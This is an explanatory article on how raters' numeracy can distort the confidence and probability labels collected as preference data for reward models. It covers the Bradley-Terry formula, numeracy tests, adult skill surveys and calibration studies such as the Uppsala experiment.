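# Rater Numeracy and Distorted Probability Feedback in Preference Data

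## What graded feedback is and what numeracy measures

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the models' answers, and then use those judgments to train later versions. Sometimes a rater only picks the better of two answers. Often the rater also gives a graded label, such as how sure they are, how much better one answer is, or how good an answer is on a scale from one to five. To do this, the rater has to turn an opinion about a text into a number or a step on a scale. People differ a good deal in how well they handle numbers, an ability psychologists call numeracy, so two raters who hold the same opinion may give different labels.

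Suppose a rater reads two answers, A and B, to a tenant's question about a deposit and reports "A, 70% sure". A hard label keeps only the choice of A, while a soft label also keeps the probabilities, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

### From a judgment to a reward

Developers usually train a reward model on a large number of human comparisons so that it can score answers. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

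Scores and choices are different kinds of thing, and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects them. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a 2026 course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modeling. With r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.35 and B scores 0.50, the difference between them, the reward gap, is 0.85, and the formula gives a 70% probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the gap enters the formula. Training adjusts the scores to make the probabilities fit the raters' labels as closely as possible.

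Inverting the formula converts a probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely something is, into a reward gap. The gap for a probability p is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). For 70%, that is the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85 again. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they change faster near the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. So if two equally convinced raters write 90% and 99%, a developer who takes both numbers at face value gets a target gap of 2.2 from the first rater and 4.6 from the second.

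### What "70%" can mean

The rater with the tenant's question may have meant that A has a 70% chance of being the right choice. This reading requires a fact that settles which choice is right. If A and B give different legal deadlines for returning a deposit, a developer can look up the deadline. A single judgment can't show whether 70% was accurate, since judgments made at 70% should be wrong three times in ten. But over many judgments, a developer can check the rater's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the judgments prove right. About seven in ten of the choices the rater marked 70% should be correct. If only 55% are, the rater is overconfident at that point of the scale.

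The rater may instead have meant that A is better by a fair margin. Strength of preference is easy to confuse with confidence, but a rater can have much of one and little of the other. If two answers are identical except for one typing error, nearly everyone can be 99% sure which is better, though the difference hardly matters. But suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and one dose is dangerous. A rater without medical training may be only 55% sure which to choose, while knowing that the right one is enormously better. No outside record shows how strongly a person prefers something, so nobody can mark a stated strength as correct or incorrect. We can only check whether the rater is consistent.

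The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that these two meanings are equivalent. In the standard derivation, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out, each answer has a certain utility for a rater, random noise shifts each utility a little, and the rater picks whichever comes out higher. The larger the difference in utility, the less often noise reverses the choice, so a strong preference and a reliable choice amount to the same thing. This assumption fails for the typing error, where the choice is very reliable and the fitted reward gap is therefore large, but the actual difference in quality is trivial.

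A third meaning of "70%" is a forecast that 70 out of 100 comparable raters would choose A. This forecast has a correct answer, but finding it requires asking all 100 raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* defines the pooled version as the average, over all raters, of each rater's own probability of choosing A. This average is 0.7 whether every rater would choose A seven times out of ten, or 70 raters would always choose A and the other 30 would always choose B. Few datasets have enough raters per comparison to estimate the share who would choose A. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes how to train a judge model so that its stated probability matches the spread of raters' preferences. Because they lacked suitable human data, the researchers used preference labels from another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

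Finally, 70 may be a grade for A alone, on a scale from 0 to 100. The grade then gives no information about B, which may have received 40 or 85. It also depends on how the rater uses the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, give the example of one annotator who scores everything between 0 and 10 and another who scores everything between 90 and 100. They argue that reference answers can fix both ends of the scale in a task such as translation, where a developer can show raters a perfect and a worthless version. Good stories vary too much for that, so there is no reference for checking a story's grade of 70.

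Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label the same conversations in two ways. In one task they graded each response from 1 to 5. In the other they saw two responses together, chose one or neither, and marked the difference as none, a little or much. The researchers subtracted one grade from the other to get an implied preference for each pair. The implied and stated preferences correlated at 0.55, and their verdicts (A, B or neither) matched in 60% of cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the tasks measure different things. They may well be right, but some of the mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency, and the study can't show how much because it didn't repeat either task in the same format.

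### Which grades developers still collect

The common formats in Lambert's survey of current practice are scales of verbal steps, not percentages such as "70% sure". Raters for the public leaderboard LMArena, for instance, use a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, so they had to favor one answer. Some projects have raters grade single answers from 1 to 5, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down. Research datasets use similar formats. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, three annotators per item gave yes-or-no verdicts on correctness and a three-way comparison that let them rate the answers about equal.

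Much of the grading then goes unused. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the comparisons to a chosen and a rejected answer before training and sets the ratings aside. He also calls data collection the most opaque part of the process, with very few open projects publishing human preference data together with the method used to collect it. The large laboratories could therefore be asking their raters for richer feedback than this in private.

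Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked annotators directly for the probability that they would prefer one story-writing system to another, after showing them samples from both. The answers yielded all five of the rankings the researchers expected between the systems, while ordinary five-point ratings yielded two. The study evaluated finished systems and involved no reward model, but it gives some support to asking for probabilities, at least from people who can use them.

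Most research on numeracy concerns percentages and frequencies. It therefore applies directly when a rater types "70%", but applying it to a rater who ticks "A better" requires a further inference.

### How psychologists test numeracy

*The numeric understanding measures* (Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, 2023) defines numeracy as "the ability to understand and use numeric information". Objective numeracy tests are short mathematics exams. The best known is the Lipkus scale, published by Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer in 2001, which has eleven questions, three of them from an older test by Schwartz and colleagues. In one question, which *The Lure of Beauty* reproduces, people work out how many out of 1,000 would be expected to get a disease if the chance of catching it is 10%. In another, which appears in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, they pick the biggest risk from 1 in 100, 1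 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

For many groups, these questions are too easy to separate good reasoners from excellent ones. In *Measuring Risk Literacy* (2012), Cokely, Galesic and colleagues gave the Lipkus scale to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students. Half got at least ten of the eleven questions right, and nobody got fewer than five. Yet in the original American samples of well-educated adults over 40, 20% failed questions about the size of a risk.

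Cokely and colleagues wrote the Berlin Numeracy Test to measure differences in numeracy among educated people. It has four questions. In the computer version, each person answers two or three of them, getting a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The result places the person in one of four groups, each meant to hold a quarter of educated people. The first question concerns a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. Of the singers, 100 are men, and of the other 500 inhabitants, 300 are men. What is the probability that a man picked at random sings in the choir? Of the 400 men, 100 sing, so the answer is 25%. Someone who divides by the 500 singers instead of the 400 men gets 20%. This kind of mistake is even easier to make on the hardest question. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with probability 20%, and any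 other with probability 5%. What is the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red? Red poisonous mushrooms make up 4% of all the mushrooms (20% of 20%), and other poisonous ones also make up 4% (5% of 80%), so the answer is 50%.

The third instrument, the Subjective Numeracy Scale from Fagerlin and colleagues in 2007, contains no mathematics. People answer eight questions about themselves on six-point scales. Four concern confidence, such as "How good are you at working with fractions?", and four concern how much the person likes and uses numerical information. It would be the easiest to give to raters because it doesn't feel like an exam. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* cites several studies in which it correlates moderately to highly with the objective tests. But Silverstein and colleagues warn against treating it as a replacement for them, because it seems to capture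 the motivation to use numbers more than the skill.

Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, also distinguish objective from subjective numeracy, and they add a component called symbolic number mapping. They measured it by having people place numbers such as 71, 230 and 780 on a line from 0 to 1,000. This is very close to what a rater does with a slider from 0 to 100, so it matters for anyone who designs rating screens. A person might solve the choir problem and still place numbers badly, or the reverse, and neither the Lipkus scale nor the Berlin test would detect this.

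### Numeracy, schooling and intelligence

Numeracy overlaps with general intelligence but is distinct from it. In the Berlin sample, scores on the adaptive Berlin test correlated at 0.48 with Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of general reasoning that uses no words or numbers, and at 0.24 with vocabulary. A correlation of 0.48 means that the two tests share about a quarter of their variation. Cokely and colleagues also tested how well people understood everyday risks, such as a weather forecast or the benefit of a cancer screening. Numeracy's standardized weight in predicting this understanding was 0.29 by itself, 0.24 with Raven's matrices in the model, and 0.17 when the Cognitive Reflection Test, three mathematics questions that measure impulsive thinking, replaced Raven's matrices. The participants came mostly from Berlin's universities and probably vary less in reasoning ability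 than the public does, so the overlap could be larger in a more mixed group of raters.

Silverstein and colleagues studied a broader group and found much the same result. For most of their tasks, adjusting for Raven's matrices and vocabulary hardly changed the effect of numeracy. The adjustment did shrink the effect in one task, where people gave probabilities for the same events over one year and over five, and the researchers scored whether the answers were consistent. That task is the closest of the set to a rater's confidence report, so some of the apparent effect of numeracy on stated probabilities may come from general reasoning ability.

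Schooling raises numeracy on average but doesn't guarantee it. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024) studied 2,813 American adults from an online panel and found higher numeracy among the more educated, after controlling for income, political knowledge and many other traits. Numeracy also varies by field of study. On the 500-point scale of the international survey described below, graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics average 304 points and other graduates 285. A company that hires only raters with degrees will get a group that is more numerate than the public, but numeracy will still vary within it.

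### How widely numeracy varies

The broadest evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, whose latest results the OECD released in December 2024. The survey tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, according to Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports an average numeracy score of 263, with Japan at 291, the United States at 249 and Chile at 214.

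| Numeracy level | Share of adults (OECD average) | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 9% | Single-step problems with whole numbers |
| Level 1 | 16% | Common fractions and percentages, in one or two steps, when the mathematics is explicit |
| Level 2 | 31% | Multi-step problems; evaluating simple claims |
| Level 3 | 31% | Problems with several conditions or data sources, in less familiar settings |
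| Level 4 | 12% | Choosing their own strategy for complex problems |
| Level 5 | 2% | Critical use of statistical concepts |

A quarter of adults are thus at Level 1 or below. People at Level 1 can handle a plain percentage, which makes the table less alarming for rating work. But the survey does not show whether they can express their own beliefs as percentages, which is a different task from working out a discount.

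Differences within a country can be larger than those between countries. In the United States, the best and worst tenths of adults are more than 160 points apart, and the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) lists the United States and Singapore as the two countries with the largest inequalities in skills. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) reports that poor numeracy is more common than poor literacy in the United States, England and Canada. A company that screens raters with a short essay will therefore pass people who read and write well but have trouble with numbers.

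Online workers are closer to the people who label data, and several studies have tested them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Cokely and colleagues gave the Berlin test to 1,612 of these workers. Nearly half (49%) scored in the lowest of the four groups, compared with about 25% of educated people elsewhere, and 13% reached the highest. A decade later, Silverstein and colleagues tested 600 workers from the same marketplace. They averaged 2.32 on the Berlin test's scale from 1 to 4, while the earlier results work out to an average of about 1.9. The workers may have become more numerate, a different kind of person may have signed up, or workers may have seen the questions before, since researchers reuse them constantly and the answers are online. Prior exposure to the questions was one reason Silverstein and colleagues wrote new ones.

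Their new single-question test was about how often a five-sided die shows an odd number in 150 throws (90 times), and 48% answered correctly. They also gave the workers three readings of a forecast with a 30% chance of rain. Only 51% picked the correct one, that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, though guessing would succeed a third of the time. This is probably the most informative figure for graded feedback, because the question concerns the meaning of a stated probability and needs no arithmetic. Fitz and colleagues, whose panel came from a different company, report an average of 6.58 out of 11 on their numeracy questions, with a wide spread (standard deviation 2.86). They had already dropped 650 people who failed an attention check, so plain inattention does not explain the spread.

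Comparable scores are hard to find for workers on Prolific, another large marketplace for online studies, and for staff at the firms that sell preference data to AI developers. Staff at these firms may be more numerate than Mechanical Turk workers, particularly where the job requires a technical degree.

### Two separate literatures

Research on preference data explains differences between raters mainly by effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges each comparison carefully with a fixed probability and otherwise labels it at random. If that probability is 0.8, a comparison that careful raters would decide for A 70% of the time comes out for A 66% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses the same two states, committed and random, and looks for incentives that keep raters committed. This kind of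 carelessness pulls every probability towards 50%, and better pay or closer checking may reduce it. But the model does not cover a conscientious rater who writes 99% to mean "fairly sure". Paying that rater to take more care would not obviously change the number, because the rater is already fully committed.

Numeracy researchers have mostly studied patients, consumers and investors. Cokely and colleagues counted more than 100 studies that had used the Lipkus scale or its predecessor by 2012, on subjects such as medical decisions, credit cards and insurance. No known study has tested the numeracy of people who label preference data and then examined a reward model trained on their labels. The time needed for testing can hardly be the reason, since the Berlin test takes about three minutes.

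## How less numerate raters use a confidence scale

The closest thing to such a study is an experiment on residents of Uppsala, Sweden, which Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) describe in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*. The participants judged statements about geography, not AI answers, but they responded in the same way as a rater who reports "A, 70% sure". They chose true or false, then stated how sure they were, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

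### The Uppsala experiment

Winman and colleagues wrote to 2,000 randomly chosen inhabitants aged 20 to 60, leaving out the student districts. Of the 332 who replied, 213 took part. Women made up 62% of the participants, but the group's schooling and income were close to the Swedish average. Each participant judged 100 statements, such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica", and rated their confidence in steps of ten percentage points. Written instructions explained that in the long run, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

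The researchers drew the statements at random from a database of countries. People who write quizzes tend to choose misleading facts, and a quiz full of them makes almost anyone look overconfident. When questions are drawn at random, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears.

Winman and colleagues measured numeracy by averaging scores from the Lipkus scale, the Berlin test and the Subjective Numeracy Scale. The three correlated only moderately, from 0.35 to 0.44. Participants also solved some of Raven's matrices and judged whether blue or yellow dots were more numerous in images shown for a fifth of a second. The dot task measures the approximate number system (the "ANS" of the title), an inborn sense of quantity that needs no symbols.

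On average, the participants got 67% of the statements right and stated a confidence of 70%, so they were overconfident by 3 percentage points. The overconfidence came from the less numerate half. In each of the two more numerate quarters, average overconfidence did not differ reliably from zero, which suggests about 6 points for the other half. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, age, scores on Raven's matrices and the share of correct answers. The last adjustment matters because a person who knows less geography but states the same confidence is more overconfident by definition. Performance on the dot task predicted neither overconfidence nor the shape of the calibration curve.

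After these adjustments, a person one standard deviation more numerate than another was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations less overconfident (standardized coefficient −0.21). One standard deviation of overconfidence was 9 points, so the difference was about 2 points, which is small compared with how much people of equal numeracy differ. The full statistical model explained 28% of the variation in overconfidence, and numeracy and the dot task together accounted for only 4 of those 28 percentage points.

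Numeracy was more strongly linked to the calibration curve, which plots the share of correct answers against stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. Less numerate participants had flatter curves, so their accuracy rose less as their stated confidence rose. Their curves also departed more from a straight line, and this was the largest effect of numeracy in the study, with a coefficient of −0.35 for non-linearity.

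### Bias, spread and non-linearity

To get these results, Winman and colleagues split each person's miscalibration into parts. They took the gap between stated confidence and the share correct at each confidence level, squared it, and averaged the squares over all judgments. The result, C, is zero for perfect calibration. With x for stated confidence and c for the share correct, it splits exactly into:

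C = (mean x − mean c)² + (s_x − s_c)² + 2 · s_x · s_c · (1 − r)

Here s_x and s_c are the standard deviations of confidence and of the share correct, and r is the correlation between the two. The formula sums a bias term, a spread term and a non-linearity term, in that order.

Suppose a rater marks 100 judgments at 60%, 100 at 80% and 100 at 100%, and gets 55%, 60% and 80% of them right, respectively. C is then 0.0275. Bias contributes 0.0225 of this, because the rater's mean confidence is 80% and mean accuracy is only 65%. Spread contributes 0.0031, because confidence ranges over 40 points and accuracy over only 25. The remaining 0.0019 comes from non-linearity, because accuracy rises by 5 points between the first two confidence levels and by 20 between the last two.

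For any one person, the non-linearity term can reflect chance or erratic use of the scale as well as a real bend. A hundred answers over six confidence levels leave about 17 per level, so chance alone typically shifts the share correct by around 11 percentage points, which lowers r just as a real bend does. Erratic use, such as marking 70% on one statement and 90% on the next for no particular reason, also lowers r. The coefficient of −0.35 could therefore partly mean that less numerate people use the scale less consistently.

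This problem affects the pooled curves of the four numeracy quarters less. Those curves clearly differed in steepness (p < 0.001), but their difference in curvature barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). So the study gives good evidence that less numerate people have flatter curves, and weaker evidence that the curvature also differs.

### How a compressed scale produces overconfidence

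Winman and colleagues had predicted a bend, from research on how people perceive numbers. The difference between 99% and 100% strikes most people as larger than the difference between 50% and 51%. In the perception of such a person, the middle of the scale is squeezed together and the ends are stretched out. The researchers describe this with a formula from a 2012 review by Zhang and Maloney, which is simplest in log-odds:

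log-odds of the perceived value = k × log-odds of the number on the scale

A person with k = 1 perceives the scale accurately, but 84% feels to a person with k = 0.5 the way 70% should.

Now suppose this person has an inner confidence of 70% and looks for the number that feels right. That number, p, has to satisfy k × log-odds(p) = log-odds(70%). The log-odds of 70% are 0.847. Dividing by k = 0.5 gives 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 84%. The rater therefore writes 84% and believes this is accurate.

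| Inner confidence | Stated if k = 0.75 | Stated if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% |
| 70% | 76% | 84% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

If the inner confidence is well calibrated, the table also gives the shape of the calibration curve, which starts flat and gets steep near the top. For k = 0.5, accuracy rises by 10 points between 69% and 84% on the scale, and by the same amount between 94% and 99%.

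The factor 1/k is this rater's log-odds slope, a, so a is 2 when k = 0.5. In general, a rater's stated log-odds are a times the calibrated log-odds. A rater with a slope of 1 is calibrated, while a slope above 1 means the rater overstates confidence and a slope below 1 means the rater understates it. The Uppsala averages imply much smaller slopes than 2. A rater who is right 67% of the time has a slope of about 1.2 if they state 70%, and about 1.4 if they state 73%. These figures are rough because an average over many judgments doesn't show how a person uses each confidence level.

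Nobody can observe inner confidence, however, so a rater may instead be using the scale faithfully but feel surer than the evidence warrants. Either explanation would produce the same labels and the same slope. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to correct the labels, but it matters to someone designing a better scale, because a new scale won't help a rater who is too sure.

Two other results from Uppsala support the scale explanation. After the quiz, participants estimated how many of the 100 statements they had judged correctly. They guessed 51 on average, far below the actual 67, and the error was not significantly related to numeracy. If less numerate people just thought too highly of their own answers, they should have overestimated this count too, at least compared with the others. These results aren't conclusive, because some participants gave very low counts after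 overlooking that pure guessing gets about 50 right. Less numerate people may make that mistake more often, which would hide any tendency to overrate their own answers.

The researchers also joined the statements in pairs, as in "France has more inhabitants than Peru and Sweden has more inhabitants than Estonia". A pair can't be more probable than either of its parts, yet the participants rated it as more probable in half of the cases, and the most numerate quarter did only slightly better than the rest. So the numerate participants' good calibration didn't come from a firm grasp of the rules of probability, but plausibly from being at ease with the scale.

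### When the error reverses

The same compression can also make people understate large shares. Someone with k = 0.5 who looks at a crowd in which 90% wear hats and reports the share as it appears to them will say 75%. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency*, 22 people watched sequences of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones, which corresponds to a slope below 1. A few did the reverse.

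It may seem odd that one distortion can have opposite effects. The reason is that there are two places where it can enter: in how a person perceives the evidence, and in how the person perceives the numbers used to report it. Call the first compression k_e and the second k_n. The person picks the number whose perceived value matches the perceived evidence, so k_n × log-odds(report) = k_e × log-odds(evidence), and the slope is

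a = k_e / k_n

A rater whose inner confidence is calibrated has k_e = 1, so a = 1/k_n, and the rater overstates that confidence. A person who is looking at a crowd and has no trouble with numbers has k_n = 1, so a = k_e, and the person understates large shares. If k_e and k_n are both 0.5, the distortions cancel and the report is accurate. People who understate large shares therefore distort what they see more than they distort the numbers.

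This makes it hard to predict how a rater will answer a given question. "How sure are you that A is better?" resembles the Uppsala task. "What share of people would prefer A?" asks for a proportion, but the rater has no crowd to look at. They may imagine one and compress the proportion, or simply convert a feeling into a number. The same rater could plausibly overstate on one of these questions and understate on the other.

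The slope is also unlikely to be a fixed trait. In *Probabilistic Inference*, Boos, Seer and colleagues (2016) had people judge probabilities in a task with urns and balls, and compared five models of their judgments. Models without distortion fitted poorly, and a model seemed to fit well only if it let distortion vary widely between people and between versions of the task. If a developer measures a rater's slope on a trivia quiz, it may therefore be wrong for that rater's comparisons of essays.

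The straight line in log-odds is only an approximation. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (2025) derives the distortion from noise in how people encode probabilities, which they do most precisely near 0% and 100% and least precisely in the middle. On this account, k summarizes how the precision of a person's perception varies across the scale, and it could change with anything that makes the evidence noisier.

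### The dispute over probability weighting

If less numerate people have a lower k_n, this should also affect how they read probabilities written by others. Research on gambling offers a way to check this. Economists use a probability weighting function to describe how much weight a gambler gives each stated chance when making decisions. Most people give small chances too much weight and large ones too little, much as if they read 90% as 75%. So less numerate people should have more strongly curved weighting functions.

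Schley and Peters (2014), in *Assessing "Economic Value"*, examined whether such distortions come from how people map written numbers onto quantities. In three studies, people with less exact mappings valued sums of money differently, and the mapping accounted for numeracy's links with valuations and risky choices. But numeracy did not predict the shape of the weighting function, as Winman and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their own results. This counts against their explanation, because numeracy should have predicted how people treated probabilities, not money.

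Patalano, Saltiel, Machlin and Barth then found the opposite, that people with higher numeracy scores distorted both amounts and probabilities less. Wills (2016) describes their study in *Barth, Patalano Co-Author Paper on How Numeracy Affects Risky Decision Making*, an article in Wesleyan University's newsletter. The ability to compare quantities at a glance made no detectable difference, as in the Uppsala dot task. Together, the two studies suggest that learned skill with numbers matters here, rather than the inborn sense of quantity.

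Other studies of gambling and insurance are inconclusive. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, about a hundred people chose between gambles. Contrary to Schley and Peters, numeracy did not correlate significantly with how much people would give up to avoid a risk. It did correlate with how much they relied on a gamble's expected value, or average payoff (0.27 for gains and 0.23 for losses). More numerate people may therefore respond to the numbers more systematically without being more or less cautious.

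Traczyk, Lenda and colleagues (2018), in *Does Fear Increase Search Effort in More Numerate People*, summarize two experiments in which emotion also played a part. In one, people said how much they would pay to insure a 500-euro camera at different probabilities of loss. An emotional description of the camera made them respond less to changes in probability, and the size of this effect depended on their numeracy. In the other, people priced insurance for a coupon while doing a separate task that showed them frightening or neutral pictures. The frightening pictures reduced sensitivity to probability only among the less numerate. If the same happens when people state probabilities, raters who label violent or abusive text may need particular attention, though neither experiment tested this.

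A disagreement like the one Schley and Peters have with Patalano's group is not very surprising. Researchers usually have to infer how people treat both money and probability from the same choices, so errors in one estimate affect the other. Replication could help, but the most systematic recent attempt did not test calibration or probability weighting. In *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce eleven published effects of numeracy with 209 Polish-speaking workers on Prolific. Six replicated with the original numeracy measures, including more consistent risk judgments and better understanding of medical risks, and two more replicated only with a measure of subjective numeracy. Numeracy did not significantly change how strongly people responded to the framing of a choice. No known study has repeated the Uppsala experiment.

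The explanation through k_n is therefore still unresolved, but the dispute doesn't affect the observation that less numerate people in Uppsala overstated their confidence.

### Overconfidence in other groups

Overconfidence of only three points is unusual. Egan (2024), in *The UK public is overconfident*, used the same format with a representative sample of 2,024 British adults, who each judged 30 statements. They were right 68% of the time, almost exactly as often as the Swedes, but their average confidence was 83%. The rough calculation above gives a slope of 2.1 for the British sample, compared with 1.2 for Uppsala.

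The two studies differed in ways that could matter. Egan's statements came from general knowledge and included some misleading ones. Only 54% of participants knew that Will Smith had won the 2022 Oscar for Best Actor, yet average confidence on that statement was 74%. The British participants answered online for a modest fee and typically spent eight minutes on the survey. The Swedes came to a laboratory, received a gift certificate worth 1,000 kronor for three sessions (or gave the money to charity), and had read an explanation of what 70% means. The two samples may also have differed in numeracy, which Egan did not measure.

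Individual statements in Egan's quiz also show the limits of a single slope. 88% of people correctly answered that Benedict Arnold was not a US president, but average confidence was only 78%. If everyone's inner confidence were calibrated and everyone had a slope above 1, average confidence should have been above 88%. Something else must pull stated confidence towards the middle on easy questions. Random variation in reporting would do so, because someone nearly certain has more room to err downwards than upwards.

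Schooling made little difference to overconfidence. Egan counted people as overconfident if their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by at least 5 points. By that measure, 84% of those with the least schooling were overconfident, compared with 79% of those with a degree. Age mattered more, with 73% of those under 25 overconfident, compared with 84% of those aged 55 or over.

Stronger differences appear in *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, where Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero tested 3,990 readers of a Dutch newspaper and 1,418 participants in a national numeracy survey. Participants read about a drug trial in which 80 of 800 untreated people died, compared with 16 of 100 who took the drug. The drug was no help, since 10% died without it and 16% with it. Participants rated how helpful the drug was and then how confident they were, both on seven-point scales. The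 share of overconfident people fell from 27% at the lowest numeracy level to 8% at the highest among the newspaper readers, and from 29% to 16% among the survey participants.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the problem itself requires comparing two fractions. Less numerate people got it wrong more often, and confidence in a wrong answer counts as overconfidence however well a person uses the scale. The study also had only one such problem. Its results are more relevant to raters who judge answers that contain statistics than to how raters use confidence scales in general. Geography statements avoid this difficulty, since judging whether France is larger than Costa Rica takes no arithmetic.

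When people forecast the size of the coronavirus pandemic, high numeracy was associated with a modest gain in calibration and expertise with a much larger one. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked people in April 2020 to predict the pandemic's scale by the end of that year. Each person gave ranges for four quantities, each wide enough that they were 75% sure it contained the true value. A perfectly calibrated person would capture three of the four on average. The 93 experts captured 1.82, the 434 highly numerate laypeople 0.68, and all 1,459 laypeople 0.49, which works out to about 0.41 for the laypeople who were not highly numerate. All four quantities concerned the same pandemic, so a person who misjudged how far it would spread could easily miss all of them, and the scores are weaker evidence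 of general calibration than the sample sizes suggest.

### What the correlations can show

These studies measured numeracy but didn't manipulate it, so a third trait could explain the results. General reasoning ability is the obvious candidate. In Uppsala, numeracy correlated at 0.46 with scores on Raven's matrices. Adjusting for those scores reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because a short test measures reasoning ability imperfectly.

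Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first idea, is harder to account for. Winman and colleagues did not adjust for it, and people who stop to ask whether they could be wrong might well give lower confidence ratings. The Cognitive Reflection Test wouldn't cleanly separate reflection from numeracy. Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that people also need numeric ability to answer its questions. Adjusting for the test would therefore remove some of the numeracy effect along with the reflection effect, making it difficult to say which trait mattered.

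Low effort is a third possible explanation, which research on preference data takes seriously. All the Uppsala participants did the tasks in the same order, with Raven's matrices and the numeracy tests before the geography quiz. A tired or bored participant would have scored badly on numeracy and then clicked through the quiz statements. Completely random clicking on this scale gives an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 50%, with a flat calibration curve, so a handful of careless participants could produce the same pattern as a misunderstanding of percentages. Adjusting for accuracy should account for the worst cases, but not for someone who thought about France and Costa Rica and then picked an arbitrary confidence level.

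It is also unclear which part of numeracy explains the Uppsala result. A third of the Uppsala score came from self-ratings on the Subjective Numeracy Scale. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* reports that people with higher subjective numeracy were more confident in their answers, even in a task that used letters instead of numbers, but no more overconfident. The self-ratings are therefore less likely to explain the Uppsala result, though the tasks were too different to rule this out. Winman and colleagues also did not ask people to place numbers on a line, the most direct measure of how people perceive a scale.

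Teaching raters about percentages only makes sense if their lack of numeracy causes the distortion. A numeracy test could still help identify raters whose percentages need checking, even if numeracy merely accompanies better calibration. But with a difference of about 2 points per standard deviation, the test would misclassify many individuals. A developer would learn more about each rater from a direct calibration test, in which raters answer factual questions and state their confidence.

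### Facts and matters of taste

All of this evidence concerns questions with a correct answer, but many preference comparisons don't have one. For those, a developer can only check whether a rater is consistent, for instance by showing them the same two poems on several occasions. If a rater who was 80% sure chose the same poem nearly every time, 80% understated how reliable the preference was. But the rater may have remembered the earlier choice. The Uppsala participants also had an instruction that defined what the number meant. Without one, the rater may have used 80% to mean how strongly they preferred the poem.

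The best argument for applying the Uppsala result to matters of taste is that the confidence scale uses the same numbers for questions of fact and of taste. A person who perceives 84% as though it were 70% should do so whether the subject is Costa Rica or a poem. This argument relies on the disputed explanation through k_n. If less numerate people were instead overconfident because they misjudged their knowledge of geography, there is no particular reason to expect them to be overconfident about poems.

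Confidence seems to work differently across tasks. Lisi (2025) compared people's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner and separated constant bias from random variation. People were underconfident in perceptual tasks, and their confidence was noisier in knowledge tasks. Estimating the calories in food fell in between. Comparing two AI answers could resemble either a perceptual or a knowledge task, depending on the pair. A rater who checks which answer gives the correct deadline for returning a deposit is drawing on knowledge. A rater who finds one of two condolence letters warmer may be doing something closer to perception, and could have a slope below 1, whereas the Uppsala participants had a slope above 1.

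## Fifty-per-cent answers and rounding

A rater's log-odds slope has no effect on an answer of 50%, because 50% has log-odds of zero. A developer still can't take every 50% at face value, because many people write 50 to mean that they have no idea, and others round to 50 from beliefs as far apart as 30% and 70%.

### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

When researchers ask for the chance of an unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, surprisingly many people answer 50%. If these people were only overestimating the danger, their answers would probably be spread over the scale rather than clustered at one number. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) found this excess of 50s when people had to come up with a number themselves, but not when they saw a scale with explicit response options. They conclude that an open question leads some people to answer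 with the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech often means "I don't know".

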